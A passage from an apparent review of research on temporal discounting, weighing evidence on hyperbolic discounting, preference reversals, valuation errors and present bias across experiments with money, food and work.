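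Noor then calculated how much monthly spending would have to rise to produce Thaler's first set of answers in someone who doesn't discount at all. The result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to the person. At one published estimate, rises of 70 cents after a month and $1.40 after one year and after ten are enough, but that estimate describes someone for whom an extra $100 is worth only 18 percent more than an extra $15. At the lowest estimate in Noor's calculation, spending would have to rise by $90 a month after one month, $371 after a year and $571 after ten years. Noor acknowledges that explaining some studies would require drastic changes. A modest expected rise in income could therefore plausibly explain part of the pattern, but it is doubtful that it explains all of it.

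### How general the pattern is

Ainslie notes that people did not reverse their preferences when experimenters paid them small sums of money during a session. They did when the reward was relief from a loud noise, and they regularly do when the money comes after weeks, months or years. One likely reason is that participants can't spend their earnings until the session is over, so getting money at minute five is no more useful than getting it at minute ten.

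The widest survey, *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022), collected answers from 13,629 people in 61 countries. Each person first chose between about a tenth of the average monthly household income now and 10 percent more in a year, which in the United States meant $500 or $550. People who took the money now were offered more for waiting, first $600 and then $750, while those who waited were offered less. The researchers used the answers to set the amounts for later questions, including a choice between payments in one year and in two. All the choices were hypothetical.

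People in every country discounted later money, with average scores between 7.1 in Japan and 14.1 in Argentina on a scale from 0 to 19. Differences between countries accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in scores. The static reversal also appeared in every country, but only in a minority of people. It was one of four main anomalies that Ruggeri and colleagues looked for, and the most common of the four appeared in 40 percent of participants. That is far below Kirby and Herrnstein's 34 out of 36, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Kirby and Herrnstein varied the delays and looked for a switch, whereas the survey moved one pair of payments by one year. A hyperbolic chooser reverses on a given pair only if k falls in the right range.

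Higher inflation was associated with steeper discounting but fewer preference reversals. People who always choose the earlier payment, however far away both payments are, never reverse their preference. The respondents were internet users, and the researchers discarded nearly half of the 25,877 original responses, many because people had rushed or failed an attention check. The remaining participants were therefore younger and better educated than the populations they came from.

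People also tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones, a pattern called the magnitude effect. In the survey, 14 percent of participants showed it in the strict sense, taking $500 now over $550 in a year but waiting a year for $5,500 rather than taking $5,000 now. *Delay discounting of monetary rewards over a wide range of amounts* (2013) used hypothetical sums from $20 to $10 million. A curve with an extra exponent, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)^s, fit best, outperforming the β-δ form. The exponent stayed roughly constant across amounts, so a person's curve for a large sum seems to be a stretched version of their curve for a small one.

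The magnitude effect makes a preference reversal weaker evidence of hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone discounts both rewards in the running example exponentially, but with each day of delay the 6 keeps 40 percent of its value and the 10 keeps 55 percent. On the day the 6 is available, the person prefers it because the 10 is worth only 5.5 to them. One day earlier, the 6 is worth 2.4 and the 10 is worth 3.0, so the person plans to wait, and their preference reverses without hyperbolic discounting.

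Results are less regular when the choices are not about money. Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), in *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, reviewed studies in which people chose when a hypothetical illness or recovery should happen. Hyperbolic curves fitted these choices better than exponential ones in at least one study. In most studies, though, between 3 and 10 percent of people preferred to have an illness sooner or a recovery later, and others didn't care about the timing. People who discount money steeply are only slightly more likely to discount health steeply. Smokers discount money more steeply than non-smokers, but Story and colleagues conclude that people often break a healthy intention because of a cue or a change of mood, neither of which is represented by the discount rate k. Other researchers question whether even the curve for money reflects impatience,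 and suggest instead that people find delayed payments hard to value.

### Predicting where the switch falls

If a hyperbola describes how someone values delay, a researcher should be able to measure k with one set of questions and then predict which other choices will reverse. In the running example, with k = 1, suppose the 6 is five days away. The person will switch from preferring the 10 to taking the 6 only if the 10 comes between about day 5.7 and day 9. If the 10 comes earlier, the person still prefers it when the 6 is immediate. If it comes later, the person already prefers the 6 five days ahead. An exponential chooser with a single rate would not reverse, whenever the 10 came.

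*In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* (Glautier and colleagues, 2022) calculated this window for each of 107 people. The researchers published their method and planned analysis before collecting the data. In the first stage, participants made 160 choices between a sum now and either £820 or £1,000 after a delay of one week to two years. The researchers used these choices to estimate a separate discount rate for each delayed sum, so that both a hyperbolic and an exponential model could allow for the magnitude effect and predict reversals.

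A computer then wrote pairs of questions for that person. In the first question of each pair, the £820 was delayed. In the second, both payments were moved earlier so that the £820 was immediate. For each model, one pair fell in the middle of the predicted window, one before it and one after it. All the money was hypothetical.

Before the window nearly everyone chose the £1,000 both times, and after it nearly everyone chose the £820 both times, as both the hyperbolic and exponential models predicted. In the middle of the window people should have switched, but very few did, and most chose the £820 both times. The two models were equally bad at predicting reversals.

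Glautier and colleagues suspect that the reversals lay at shorter delays than the ones they tested, somewhere between the pairs where people chose the larger sum both times and the pairs where they chose the smaller sum both times. They had estimated discount rates from delays averaging 4.3 months and applied them to delays averaging 54.4 months, but people discounted the long delays more than the curves implied. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the predictions put reversals at the wrong delays than that reversals don't occur. The sample was also selective. Of the 282 people who finished the first stage, the researchers excluded 89 whose answers didn't fall steadily enough with delay and 84 for whom the exponential model couldn't predict a reversal. They lost two more to a computing error.

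Earlier tests had given mixed results. In 2010, Kable and Glimcher added 60 days to both delays and looked at the choices that should have reversed according to each person's hyperbola. Most people didn't change their choices, and those who did were as likely to switch in the wrong direction as in the right one. In 2019, Pope and colleagues found that smokers, who had steeper curves, needed a longer front-end delay than non-smokers before they chose the larger reward. This difference between the groups fits the theory, but the study did not check whether each person switched at the point predicted from their own curve.

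These results are stronger evidence than the many reports that a hyperbola fits people's answers well. Researchers who fit a curve choose k after seeing the answers, and quite different theories can then fit similarly well. An exponential, for example, rules out the preference reversals that a hyperbola predicts, but the two curves can give similar present values. If the hyperbola has k = 0.1 per month and the exponential is chosen to agree with it at one year, the present values of a £1,000 payment are £909 under the hyperbola and £936 under the exponential at one month, £625 and £674 at six months, and £294 and £207 at two years. Each of these gaps is smaller than the £150 that separated most of the immediate sums Glautier and colleagues offered against £1,000.

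Which curve fits better can also depend on the fitting method. Most studies that favour the hyperbola fitted it to indifference points by least squares. Studies that instead calculate the probability of each choice under each model show no clear advantage for it. Glautier and colleagues used the second method, and a single-rate exponential gave by far the best overall fit to their data, although a single-rate hyperbola was the best fit for slightly more individuals. When the researchers held the rates from the first stage fixed and used them to predict the second, the two-rate hyperbola did better than the two-rate exponential for 75 of the 107 people. Even so, it could not predict how far ahead of a temptation a particular person would change their mind, which someone would need to know to decide when to commit.

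## Whether the hyperbolic curve shows impatience or difficulty in valuing delay

A fitted hyperbola may predict reversals poorly because people's answers depend on both how much they mind waiting and how well they can value a delayed payment. Suppose someone discounts exponentially and loses 4 percent of a payment's value with each month of delay. For this person, $50 is worth $48 if paid in one month, about $31 in a year and $1.62 in seven years. Few people can work that out in their heads. If this person guesses $42, $30 and $15 instead, the guesses imply a monthly loss of 16 percent over one month, 4 percent over a year and 1.4 percent over seven years. The person looks like a hyperbolic discounter only because the guesses change too little with the delay.

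### Payments that shrink without a delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this explanation by removing the wait. They asked 500 people to value payments such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times, with each step removing 4 percent of what was left. The money came immediately regardless of the number of steps, so the one right answer was the stated sum multiplied by 0.96 for each step. The same people also valued delayed payments, with a month of delay in place of each step. Both tasks used price lists in which the alternative sum fell by $2 a row. Some participants received real money for their choices about shrunk payments, but the delayed payments were hypothetical, which allowed delays of up to seven years.

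People undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued payments that had shrunk many times. If each shrinkage counts as a month, the share of value the payments seemed to lose per year fell by about 5 percentage points with every extra year, compared with about 6 points for real delays. When the researchers fitted the β-δ model to the shrunk payments, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but also found a β of 0.85, which implies that $50 shrunk once is worth about $41 instead of $48. This β can only reflect mistakes, because every shrunk payment was immediate, but in a study of delay economists would normally take it as strong evidence of present bias. The β for the delayed payments was 0.77.

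Two curves can look alike for different reasons, so Enke and colleagues also checked whether the same people gave similar answers in both tasks. After allowing for the number of steps or months, the correlation was 0.34, about as high as the correlation between people's answers to the same questions about delay asked several months apart. Most of the variation between people is still unexplained, and some of it could be real differences in patience.

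### Doubtful answers and harder sums

In another experiment, 645 people valued hypothetical delayed payments and then stated how certain they were that their true valuation lay in the $2 range their choices implied. They expressed some doubt about three-quarters of their answers. In the doubtful answers, the apparent yearly loss of value was 4.5 times as high for delays of about a month as for delays of seven years, compared with only twice as high in the certain answers. Enke and colleagues describe confident people as nearly exponential, though an exponential discounter's yearly loss would be the same at every delay.

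A stricter comparison set apart the answers that people were certain of and repeated when asked the same question again. In these answers, the yearly loss fell only a tenth as fast as in the others. The researchers infer that valuation errors cause at least 90 percent of the fall. They found a similar link between doubt and the hyperbolic pattern when 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers with delays of up to a year.

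People who doubt their answers may differ from confident people in other ways, so the researchers also made the task harder for a new group of 302. Some saw the payments as sums, with $40 written as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", and others saw the dates in a similar form. They had 25 seconds to answer. Average doubt rose from 22 to 35 percent, and the apparent yearly loss fell by 8.8 percentage points with each extra year of delay, compared with 6.9 in the easier version. The experiment can't separate the effect of the sums from that of the time limit, but the curve became more hyperbolic even though the rewards stayed the same.

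### Moving both payments

A front-end delay avoids much of this difficulty because the interval between the two payments stays the same. In the experiment with 500 people, delaying both payments by a further four or six months reduced the apparent yearly loss by 4.2 percentage points, as present bias predicts. Adding the same number of shrinking steps to both immediate payments raised it by 3.8 points. Valuation errors therefore can't explain the effect of the front-end delay, and may even make it look smaller than it is.

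The effect was no larger among people who doubted their answers, and harder sums, if anything, cancelled it. Enke and colleagues therefore recommend measuring present bias with a front-end delay instead of inferring β from the shape of the curve. In their data, the front-end delay implied a much smaller bias than the fitted β did. Some preference for immediate rewards seems to be real. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) found one in choices about work, and it was stronger when the consequence was certain.

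### Did people misunderstand the task?

The method came from a study of gambling. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes, for example with $25 in ten of them and nothing in the rest. In the lottery version, they would get the contents of one random box. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would get the average of all the boxes, which is $2.50 in this example. People overvalued small chances of winning and undervalued large ones, and they made similar errors with the riskless averages. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk comes from how hard the boxes are to value.

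The research blog Data Colada objected that the experiment had confused its participants, three-quarters of whom got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued the riskless averages correctly but still misvalued the lotteries. The blog also pointed out that careless answers tend to fall near the middle of the scale, which makes small chances look overvalued and large ones undervalued.

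Careless answers could distort the values of shrunk payments in the same way. Someone who picks rows at random from a list that runs from $2 to $50 will give an average value of $26, which is too low for $50 shrunk once and far too high for $50 shrunk 84 times. People who are careless in both tasks will also give similar answers in both, which could explain part of the correlation. But this objection doesn't show that the hyperbola measures impatience, because careless answers to questions about delay would bend that curve too.

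Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to teach the task, and that errors fell sharply as people received feedback. Even among people who answered every question correctly, the average valuation of the riskless boxes was still wrong in the same direction as for lotteries. This is compatible with the blog's result, since a median can be correct while a sizeable minority makes errors that mostly go one way. Oprea's main evidence was that people who made larger errors with the riskless boxes also valued lotteries further from their average payoff. This correlation was similarly strong in the group that answered every question correctly.

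Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested both the mirror method and the use of confidence ratings in experiments on risk with more than 4,000 people. Some of their riskless questions offered a choice between a plain sum and one that people had to calculate. Someone who made no errors would have chosen the plain sum half the time. When participants had to describe the possible payoffs before choosing, those who mistook the riskless question for a gamble chose the plain sum 71 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the others. Mistakes on the comprehension questions also predicted later misreadings, even though participants had received feedback. This result counts against Oprea's reply.

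Bernheim and colleagues then asked people why they lacked full confidence in a choice. For half of the risky choices, a main reason was that the option they had picked was risky. A main reason implied that they might have chosen badly in only 22 percent of cases. Low confidence is therefore weak evidence of error when people choose between gambles.

These objections apply less directly to delay. Enke and colleagues told participants repeatedly that the shrunk payments were immediate. They compared the two curves using only the task each person did first, so people valuing shrunk payments had not yet seen a question about delay and had little reason to confuse the two. They also checked that people understood the certainty question to be about their own valuation, not about whether the money would arrive. People might still have felt unsure simply because two sums seemed about equally good,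 so the estimate that errors cause 90 percent of the fall is probably less secure than the results for shrunk payments.

### A patient agent that forecasts with noise

Difficulty in valuing a future reward can also produce an exact hyperbola. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes an agent that cares about next year as much as today but has to estimate what a future reward will be worth.

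1. The true values of rewards of a certain kind vary around an average of 0, with variance V.
2. The agent imagines a reward that is t days away and arrives at its true value plus a random error. The variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, so it is N × t.
3. Because the agent knows that its estimate is unreliable, it moves the estimate towards the average. If values and errors follow normal distributions, the best correction is to multiply the estimate by V/(V + Nt).
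4. Dividing the top and bottom by V gives 1/(1 + αt), where α = N/V.

The random errors cancel out, so the average forecast for a reward worth u is u/(1 + αt). The agent therefore acts as if it had the discount function d(t) = 1/(1 + αt), with α in place of k. With α = 1 per day, its average forecasts for the rewards of 6 and 10 equal the hyperbolic values in the running example, so it usually chooses the 10 five days ahead but the 6 once the 6 is available.

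The exact hyperbola depends on the assumption in step 2. If the variance grows more slowly than in proportion to the delay, the discount rate still falls over time. Discounting would be exponential only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

If a kind of reward has a nonzero average value, the agent's forecasts move towards that average. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a distant pothole but can't see it clearly. Hitting it would lose the driver 4 units of utility, while hitting most potholes would lose only about 1. In the example, the driver's average forecast of the loss is 1.3. Swerving would lose 2, so the driver stays on course and loses 4. The driver would have swerved if they had seen the pothole clearly, but an observer who knew its size might think the driver cared too little about the future.

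The agent changes its choice as the rewards approach because its information improves, so strictly speaking the change isn't a dynamic reversal. An experimenter who knows the true value of both rewards could easily mistake it for one. The agent has no reason to commit in advance, because its later choice will be based on a better forecast.

Gabaix and Laibson's model implies that people should become more patient when they can picture the future more clearly. They cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 percent per second in an abstract computer task, but hardly at all in a foraging task with the same timing. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova found in *Waiting to Choose* (2022) that people divided work between two dates more patiently if they had an hour to think first.

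The experiments with shrunk payments fit this model less well. Enke and colleagues found that people's answers varied more as the delay grew, as the model requires. But this variation increased almost as much with the number of shrinking steps, even though no one had to forecast anything. They conclude that the main difficulty is combining the amount and the delay into one value, not picturing the future.

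### Intervals, similarity and simple rules

Subadditivity, an older explanation, could also account for the answers to Thaler's questions. It holds that people discount a period more heavily when they consider it in parts. Suppose a six-month delay reduces the value someone places on money to 80 percent, whether the delay starts today or six months from now. Two such delays in a row would reduce it to 64 percent, but when asked about the whole year at once, the same person says 67 percent.

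Valuations of 80 percent for a payment six months away and 67 percent for one a year away fit a hyperbola with k = 0.5 per year. That hyperbola predicts that a person choosing between the two dates will value the later payment at 83 percent of the same payment in six months. The subadditive person still values it at 80 percent. If they compare rewards only by the interval between them, moving both rewards by the same length of time will never reverse their choice.

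*Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (Read, 2001) reports three experiments that found strong evidence of subadditive discounting but no evidence that people were more patient about later periods. *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* (Read and Roelofsma, 2003) also reports subadditive discounting when people stated an amount instead of choosing between two, and suggests that this effect alone might explain all the results.

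Enke and colleagues think subadditivity is itself a valuation error. Splitting an interval in two raised the apparent yearly loss by about 8 percentage points for delayed payments and about 10 for shrunk ones. The effect was much smaller in answers people were certain of. But subadditivity can't explain why a front-end delay made people more patient in the same study and in Kirby and Herrnstein's experiment.

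Rubinstein (2003), in *"Economics and Psychology"? The Case of Hyperbolic Discounting*, argued that economists could reject hyperbolic discounting just as easily as exponential discounting, using the same kind of evidence. He proposed instead that people look for similarities between the options. When the choice is between a reward of 6 in five days and 10 in six days, the delays seem much the same, so a person ignores them and chooses the 10. When the choice is between 6 today and 10 tomorrow, the delays seem different, so they now matter and the person may take the 6.

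A similarity rule can also produce choices that no discount function allows. A person offered 6 in ten days, 8 in eleven days or 10 in twelve days might ignore each one-day difference and prefer the 8 to the 6 and the 10 to the 8. But if a two-day difference is large enough to notice, they might prefer the 6 to the 10. These preferences are circular, whereas a discount function always ranks the rewards in order because it gives each one a single value.

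Ericson, White and colleagues (2015), in *Money Earlier or Later?*, found that simple rules predicted choices better than discounting models, including the hyperbolic one. The rules combine the absolute and proportional differences between the two amounts and between the two delays. A one-day difference in delay is proportionally larger when both rewards are soon, so such a rule can also produce a preference reversal.

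*Time and Effort Discounting* explains that a hyperbolic curve can also arise when people don't know how likely they are to lose the reward, because a reward that is still available after a long wait is probably at little risk.

### Reversals and demand for commitment

All these explanations can produce a similar curve from choices made at one sitting, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. The table shows what each one predicts if it is the only cause.

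| Explanation | Does bringing both rewards closer reverse the choice? | Does the person want to commit? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic preferences | Yes, for some pairs of rewards | Yes, if they foresee the reversal |
| Errors in combining amount and delay | Not in the direction that present bias predicts | No, but they may want help with the valuation |
| Noisy forecasts | Yes, on average | No, they want to keep their options open |
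| Subadditive discounting | No, if the interval stays the same | No |
| Similarity and other simple rules | Yes, if the delay matters more when it is close | The rules alone don't settle this |

People who misjudge the value of delayed rewards need help estimating it rather than limits on their options. Enke and Graeber, in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Such advice would be less helpful to someone who knows what the rewards are worth but expects to give in to temptation anyway.

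*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), a study of choices about personal data, proposes distinguishing present bias from uncertainty by asking whether people prefer precommitment or flexibility. But a refusal to commit is hard to interpret, because naive hyperbolic discounters also see no need for commitment. Willingness to pay to keep both options open would be a clearer sign of uncertainty. Gabaix and Laibson's agent would pay because it expects to know more later, while a naive discounter who is sure of the plan would not. A wish to commit is better evidence of a self-control problem, although some people accept commitment devices out of confusion.

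## Experiments that return to the same people when the date arrives

A static reversal doesn't have to lead to a dynamic one. In *Four days later in Cincinnati*, Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) describe a teenage boy who would take $100 now over $110 in four weeks because his girlfriend's birthday comes in between, but would wait for the $110 if both dates were after it. To find out whether people will change a plan, researchers have to return when the date arrives and offer the same rewards again.

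Making both choices matter to the person is difficult. If the first one doesn't count, people may answer carelessly or pick the option that looks more respectable. Halevy compares three solutions. The experimenter can pay for both choices, but then a person may take the later payment once and the sooner payment once to spread the money out. The experimenter can keep the second choice secret and pay only for that one, but the surprise may make people wonder what else they haven't been told. Or the experimenter can announce both choices and pay for one at random, but then people may give the same answer twice as a hedge.

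### Choices about money

In 1983 Ainslie and Haendel offered 23 patients in a substance abuse programme a sum of money on Friday or 25 percent more on the following Monday. On the Friday, the patients could choose again. Over repeated rounds, they switched to the sooner payment 26 times and to the later one only 4 times. Sayman and Öncüler used almost the same design with 38 business students in 2009 and found the opposite, with 29 switches to the sooner payment and 66 to the later one. Read and colleagues suspect that participants in both experiments influenced one another, since they met daily. The patients may also have known that their first choice wasn't binding.

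Read and colleagues therefore ran two experiments by email. In the first, 128 people made choices on four consecutive Tuesdays. The options were always £1 and one week apart, such as £20 within a day or £21 in a week. Pilot tests had shown that a premium much larger or smaller than £1 would leave little room for people to switch in both directions. Each week, one participant in fifteen received real money for one of their choices.

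On the first Tuesday, 47 percent of people took the sooner payment when it was almost immediate, compared with 38 or 39 percent when it was further away, which is the usual static pattern. But when the three delayed pairs came due, 41, 37 and 39 percent took the sooner payment, almost exactly the proportions that had planned to. Some individuals did change their minds between their first and last choices about the same pair, with 44 switches to the sooner payment and 42 to the later one.

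In the second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later, the researchers unexpectedly offered them the choice again, with the $20 certificate now to be sent within an hour. Nineteen people switched to the $20 certificate and 20 switched to the $21 certificate. Among the 76 people who were certain to receive whatever they chose, 6 switched to the $20 certificate and 8 to the $21 certificate.

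Some supporters of hyperbolic discounting objected that participants may have remembered their first answers and wanted to seem consistent. That could explain why few people switched, but not why those who did were as likely to become more patient as less patient.

Halevy looked at each student's pattern of answers. The students stated how much they would need in a week to give up an immediate $100, and how much they would need in five weeks to give up $100 due in four weeks. Four weeks later, when the second $100 had become immediate, they answered the second question again. He repeated the experiment with other students, who waited five weeks and didn't know in advance what the second part would involve. The table sorts the students by which of their three amounts were equal.

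| Equal amounts | Property satisfied | First experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency | 41 | 22 |
| Both amounts stated on the first date | Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| The advance amount and the later immediate amount | Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| Both immediate amounts | Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
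| None | None | 24 | 16 |

A hyperbolic discounter with fixed preferences belongs in the fourth row and asks for more money when the $100 is immediate than when it is weeks away. Only 3 students in the first experiment and 5 in the second fit this description. The total is still 8 out of 176 if amounts one row apart on the price list count as equal.

The second row is just as much a problem for studies done in one sitting. The 37 students in this row looked like exponential discounters on the first date, but they later changed their answers. The 18 students in the third row looked as if they would break their plans and then kept them.

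Among all the students whose answers changed between the advance choice and the immediate one, 37 of 61 in the first experiment and 22 of 34 in the second became more impatient. Neither result is clearly different from an even split. Together they make 59 of 95, which suggests there may be a modest lean towards impatience. Chance would produce a majority that large, in either direction, only about once in 40 times. A shortage of cash could explain much of the lean. Of the 37 students who became more impatient in the first experiment, 18 had taken every immediate payment on at least one of the two lists about immediate money.

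*Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* (Harrison, Lau and Yoo, 2024) used data from a sample of Danish adults drawn to represent the population, because students are an unusual group. In autumn 2009, 413 people each made 40 choices between sums of 1,500 or 3,000 kroner and larger sums two weeks to a year later. Each person had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for one of the choices. The researchers interviewed 182 of them again between April and October 2010.

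The researchers estimated a β-δ discount function for each interview and tested whether the first predicted the same choices as the second. They didn't check whether a person reversed a particular choice. The average β was 1.002 in the first interview and 0.989 in the second, showing almost no present bias in either. The yearly discount rate for future payments fell from 10.9 to 7.5 percent between the interviews. The researchers rejected dynamic consistency for the population as a whole and estimated that only 31.5 percent of Danes were consistent, allowing for small differences.

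This inconsistency doesn't look much like giving in to temptation. At the first interview, someone with the average values would have valued a payment due a year after the second interview at about 90 percent of an equal payment on the day of the second interview. At the second interview, they would have valued it at 92 percent, so they would have become more patient. For waits shorter than about four months, the same averages imply that they would have become slightly less patient.

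The result also depends on how Harrison and colleagues modelled attitudes to risk, which they had to measure to estimate how much people value extra money. Their main model allows people to give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. When they made the more common assumption that people weight probabilities correctly, they could not reject dynamic consistency. They also describe an experiment in which Janssens and colleagues used Halevy's design with farming households in Nigeria, with a one-month delay, and found that 57 percent of people chose consistently.

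### Choices about food and work

People can save money or borrow against it, so someone who takes $20 today doesn't have to spend it today. Their choice may depend more on the interest rates they can get elsewhere than on when they want to enjoy themselves. Food and work are better tests because people usually eat a snack when they get it and feel the effort of a task while they do it.

In 1998 Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose between fruit and junk food for the following week, then let them choose again just before they received the snack. Read and colleagues give the results for four groups of 50 people. Of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit, 70 switched to junk food. Only 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. People who were hungry at both choices rarely planned to eat fruit. But of the 37 people who had planned to eat fruit and weren't hungry either time, 23 still switched.

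This is a much larger and more lopsided change than any of the email experiments produced, but immediacy may not be the only cause. Read and colleagues point out that immediately available food is usually close by, and that seeing or smelling it can create an appetite. Someone might choose fruit over bacon in an odourless room even if both were ready, then switch to bacon after smelling it, even if it would take longer to prepare. The experiment also relies on the assumption that fruit is the larger, later reward for everyone who chose it.

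*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) reports a seven-week experiment on tedious work. The 102 participants, drawn from a pool at the University of California, Berkeley, transcribed lines of blurry Greek letters and completed rows in the computer game Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In the first week they divided a workload between the second and third weeks, and in the second week they divided it again. One of the two weeks' decisions, picked at random, determined how much they had to do.

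The participants divided each workload at five exchange rates. At one of them, each task done in the second week removed only half a task from the third, and at another it removed one and a half. Varying the rates let the researchers measure how strongly people prefer to spread work evenly, which they need to know to estimate β. Everyone who finished received $100 in the last week, however they had divided the work. Participants also had to do ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so they had recent experience of the work both times and couldn't avoid logging in by moving all their tasks to another week.

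People assigned about 9 percent more work to the second week when they chose a week in advance than when they chose on the day. In the version of the paper published in 2015, the estimate of β for work is 0.89. Suppose that the unpleasantness of a day's work rises with the square of the number of tasks, and that someone has to divide 50 tasks between two days. In advance, they would choose 25 and 25. On the first day, with a β of 0.89, they would do about 23.5 and leave 26.5 for later. The same participants also divided money between dates, with cash available immediately in the laboratory, and their β for money was 0.99.

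Halevy doubts that the contrast is due to the type of reward. The participants made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and their later ones online, and the two sets had different chances of counting. In a second version with equal chances, people put off a clearly larger share of the work only at high exchange rates. Halevy thinks this is hard to reconcile with the model the researchers used to estimate β.

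### Predicting one's own choices

A change of plan doesn't show whether the person expected it. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked people how much work they would do at various wages and to predict what they would choose on a later date. The researchers used the choices to estimate β and the predictions to estimate the β that people believe they will have. The believed β is 1 for a naive person and equals the true β for a fully sophisticated one.

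People's true β was between 0.81 and 0.84, but they believed it was between 1.00 and 1.01. They showed no sign of expecting to work less than they had predicted, but on average they did, even though the researchers reminded them of their predictions before they chose. Fedyk (2024) found much the same with a similar design, and also asked people about other participants. Their own β was between 0.82 and 0.86 and they believed it was slightly above 1, but they estimated other participants' β at 0.87. They seem to have understood present bias in others quite well without expecting it in themselves.

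Participants in both experiments received their pay after finishing all the work. Because the pay was always in the future, the researchers couldn't estimate separate values of β for money and work. They assumed the two were equal, which the results from Berkeley make doubtful.

A later online experiment removed this assumption by giving people all their pay on the evening of the last day. It ran on three consecutive days, and 115 people completed it. Participants chose how many jobs to do at wages of 1 to 9 pence per job. Each job involved typing strings of characters, and each extra job took more typing than the one before, so that few people would choose the maximum. On the first day participants chose for all three days, on the second for that day and the next, and on the third for that day only. One of the choices made for each day counted.

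This schedule put the pay in the future on the first two days and made it effectively immediate on the third. The table, which ignores ordinary discounting over such short delays, shows how a present-biased person would weigh the wage against the work in three of the choices.

| When the person chooses | When the work takes place | Weight on the wage | Weight on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Day 2 | β for money | 1 |
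| Day 2 | Day 3 | β for money | β for work |
| Day 3 | Day 3 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows differ only in the weight on the work. If people agree to do more on day 3 than on day 2, β for work is below 1. The first and third rows differ only in the weight on the wage, so if people work more on the day they are paid, β for money is below 1. The earlier experiments had no choice corresponding to the third row.

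The table also shows that present bias about money and present bias about work can cancel out. If β were the same for both, the balance between wage and work would be the same in the second row as in the third, and a strongly present-biased person could still carry out their plan for day 3 exactly.

Participants assigned 14 percent more typing tasks to future days than to the present one, a difference of 4.17 tasks. Estimates of β for work ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the assumptions. Immediate pay made almost no difference. Estimates of β for money ranged from 0.93 to 1.09, and none was reliably different from 1. Individuals still differed widely, with 41 people behaving as if they were present-biased about money and 39 as if they had the opposite bias.

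Participants could earn 20 pence if one of their predictions, picked at random, was within two tasks of their actual choice. The researchers kept this reward small because a larger one would have acted as a commitment device by giving people a reason to stick to their predictions. People predicted that they would assign 3.09 more tasks to future days than to the present one, about three-quarters of the true difference. Their believed β for work was between 0.80 and 0.88. The researchers could make individual estimates for 77 people, 59 of whom correctly predicted the direction of their bias about work.

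These people seem to have been more self-aware than those in the two earlier experiments, perhaps partly because they were predicting a day or two ahead instead of a week. But the evidence for partial sophistication is weaker than the averages suggest. With separate values for money and work, the believed β was not reliably different from either the true β or 1, so the estimates don't rule out full sophistication or complete naivety.

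The main analysis also covers only 80 of the 115 people. The researchers left out some participants with missing or unvarying answers, and those who most often broke any of three rules for sensible choices. One rule was that people should not choose less work for a later day than for an earlier one. Someone with the opposite of present bias would regularly break this rule, so excluding people for breaking it probably made the bias about work look stronger. The test for money was also weak, because people earned only about 35 pence a day from the jobs they chose.

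### When the choice is certain to count

In nearly all these experiments, researchers carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random. A person deciding whether to work today therefore faces only a small chance that the decision will count, which may weaken the temptation to put the work off.

Reddinger tested this with 180 online workers, who counted the zeros in strings of digits. On a Monday, they divided a workload between that Wednesday and the following one, and on the first Wednesday they divided it again. In the usual version, with five exchange rates on each of two days, every decision had a one-in-ten chance of counting. The estimate of β was 0.895, close to the figure from Berkeley. Other workers knew that only one exchange rate mattered, at which they could do 360 tasks on the first Wednesday, 288 a week later, or a mixture. Before making their second decision,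 some of them also learned that it would definitely count. For this subset, the estimate was 0.281, meaning they gave next week's work little more than a quarter of the weight of today's.

The estimate is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.65. It is also unclear whether certainty itself caused the drop. β was 0.775 when workers didn't know which rate mattered and their decision had a one-in-five chance of counting. When they knew the rate and the chance was one in two, β was 0.336, almost as low as when the decision was certain to count. Most of the drop therefore came before certainty, and having only one rate to think about may have contributed to it. Even so, the experiment suggests that the usual method underestimates present bias about work. The method seems less likely to explain the results for money, since certainty didn't shift choices towards the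 sooner payment in the gift-certificate experiment.

### Pooling the estimates

Individual estimates of β vary so much that two groups of researchers have combined them. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates from 28 articles that used the method from Berkeley, in which people divide a budget between two dates instead of choosing one date or the other. The average β was between 0.95 and 0.97. The type of reward was the main source of differences between studies. Studies that used money found no present bias on average, while the corrected estimates for work were between 0.90 and 0.99.

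Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021), in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, also included other methods and found a stronger bias. Across 81 estimates from 62 papers, β averaged 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, including food, work and health. Their updated version, *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, covers 86 studies. After correction for selective reporting, β is 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857).

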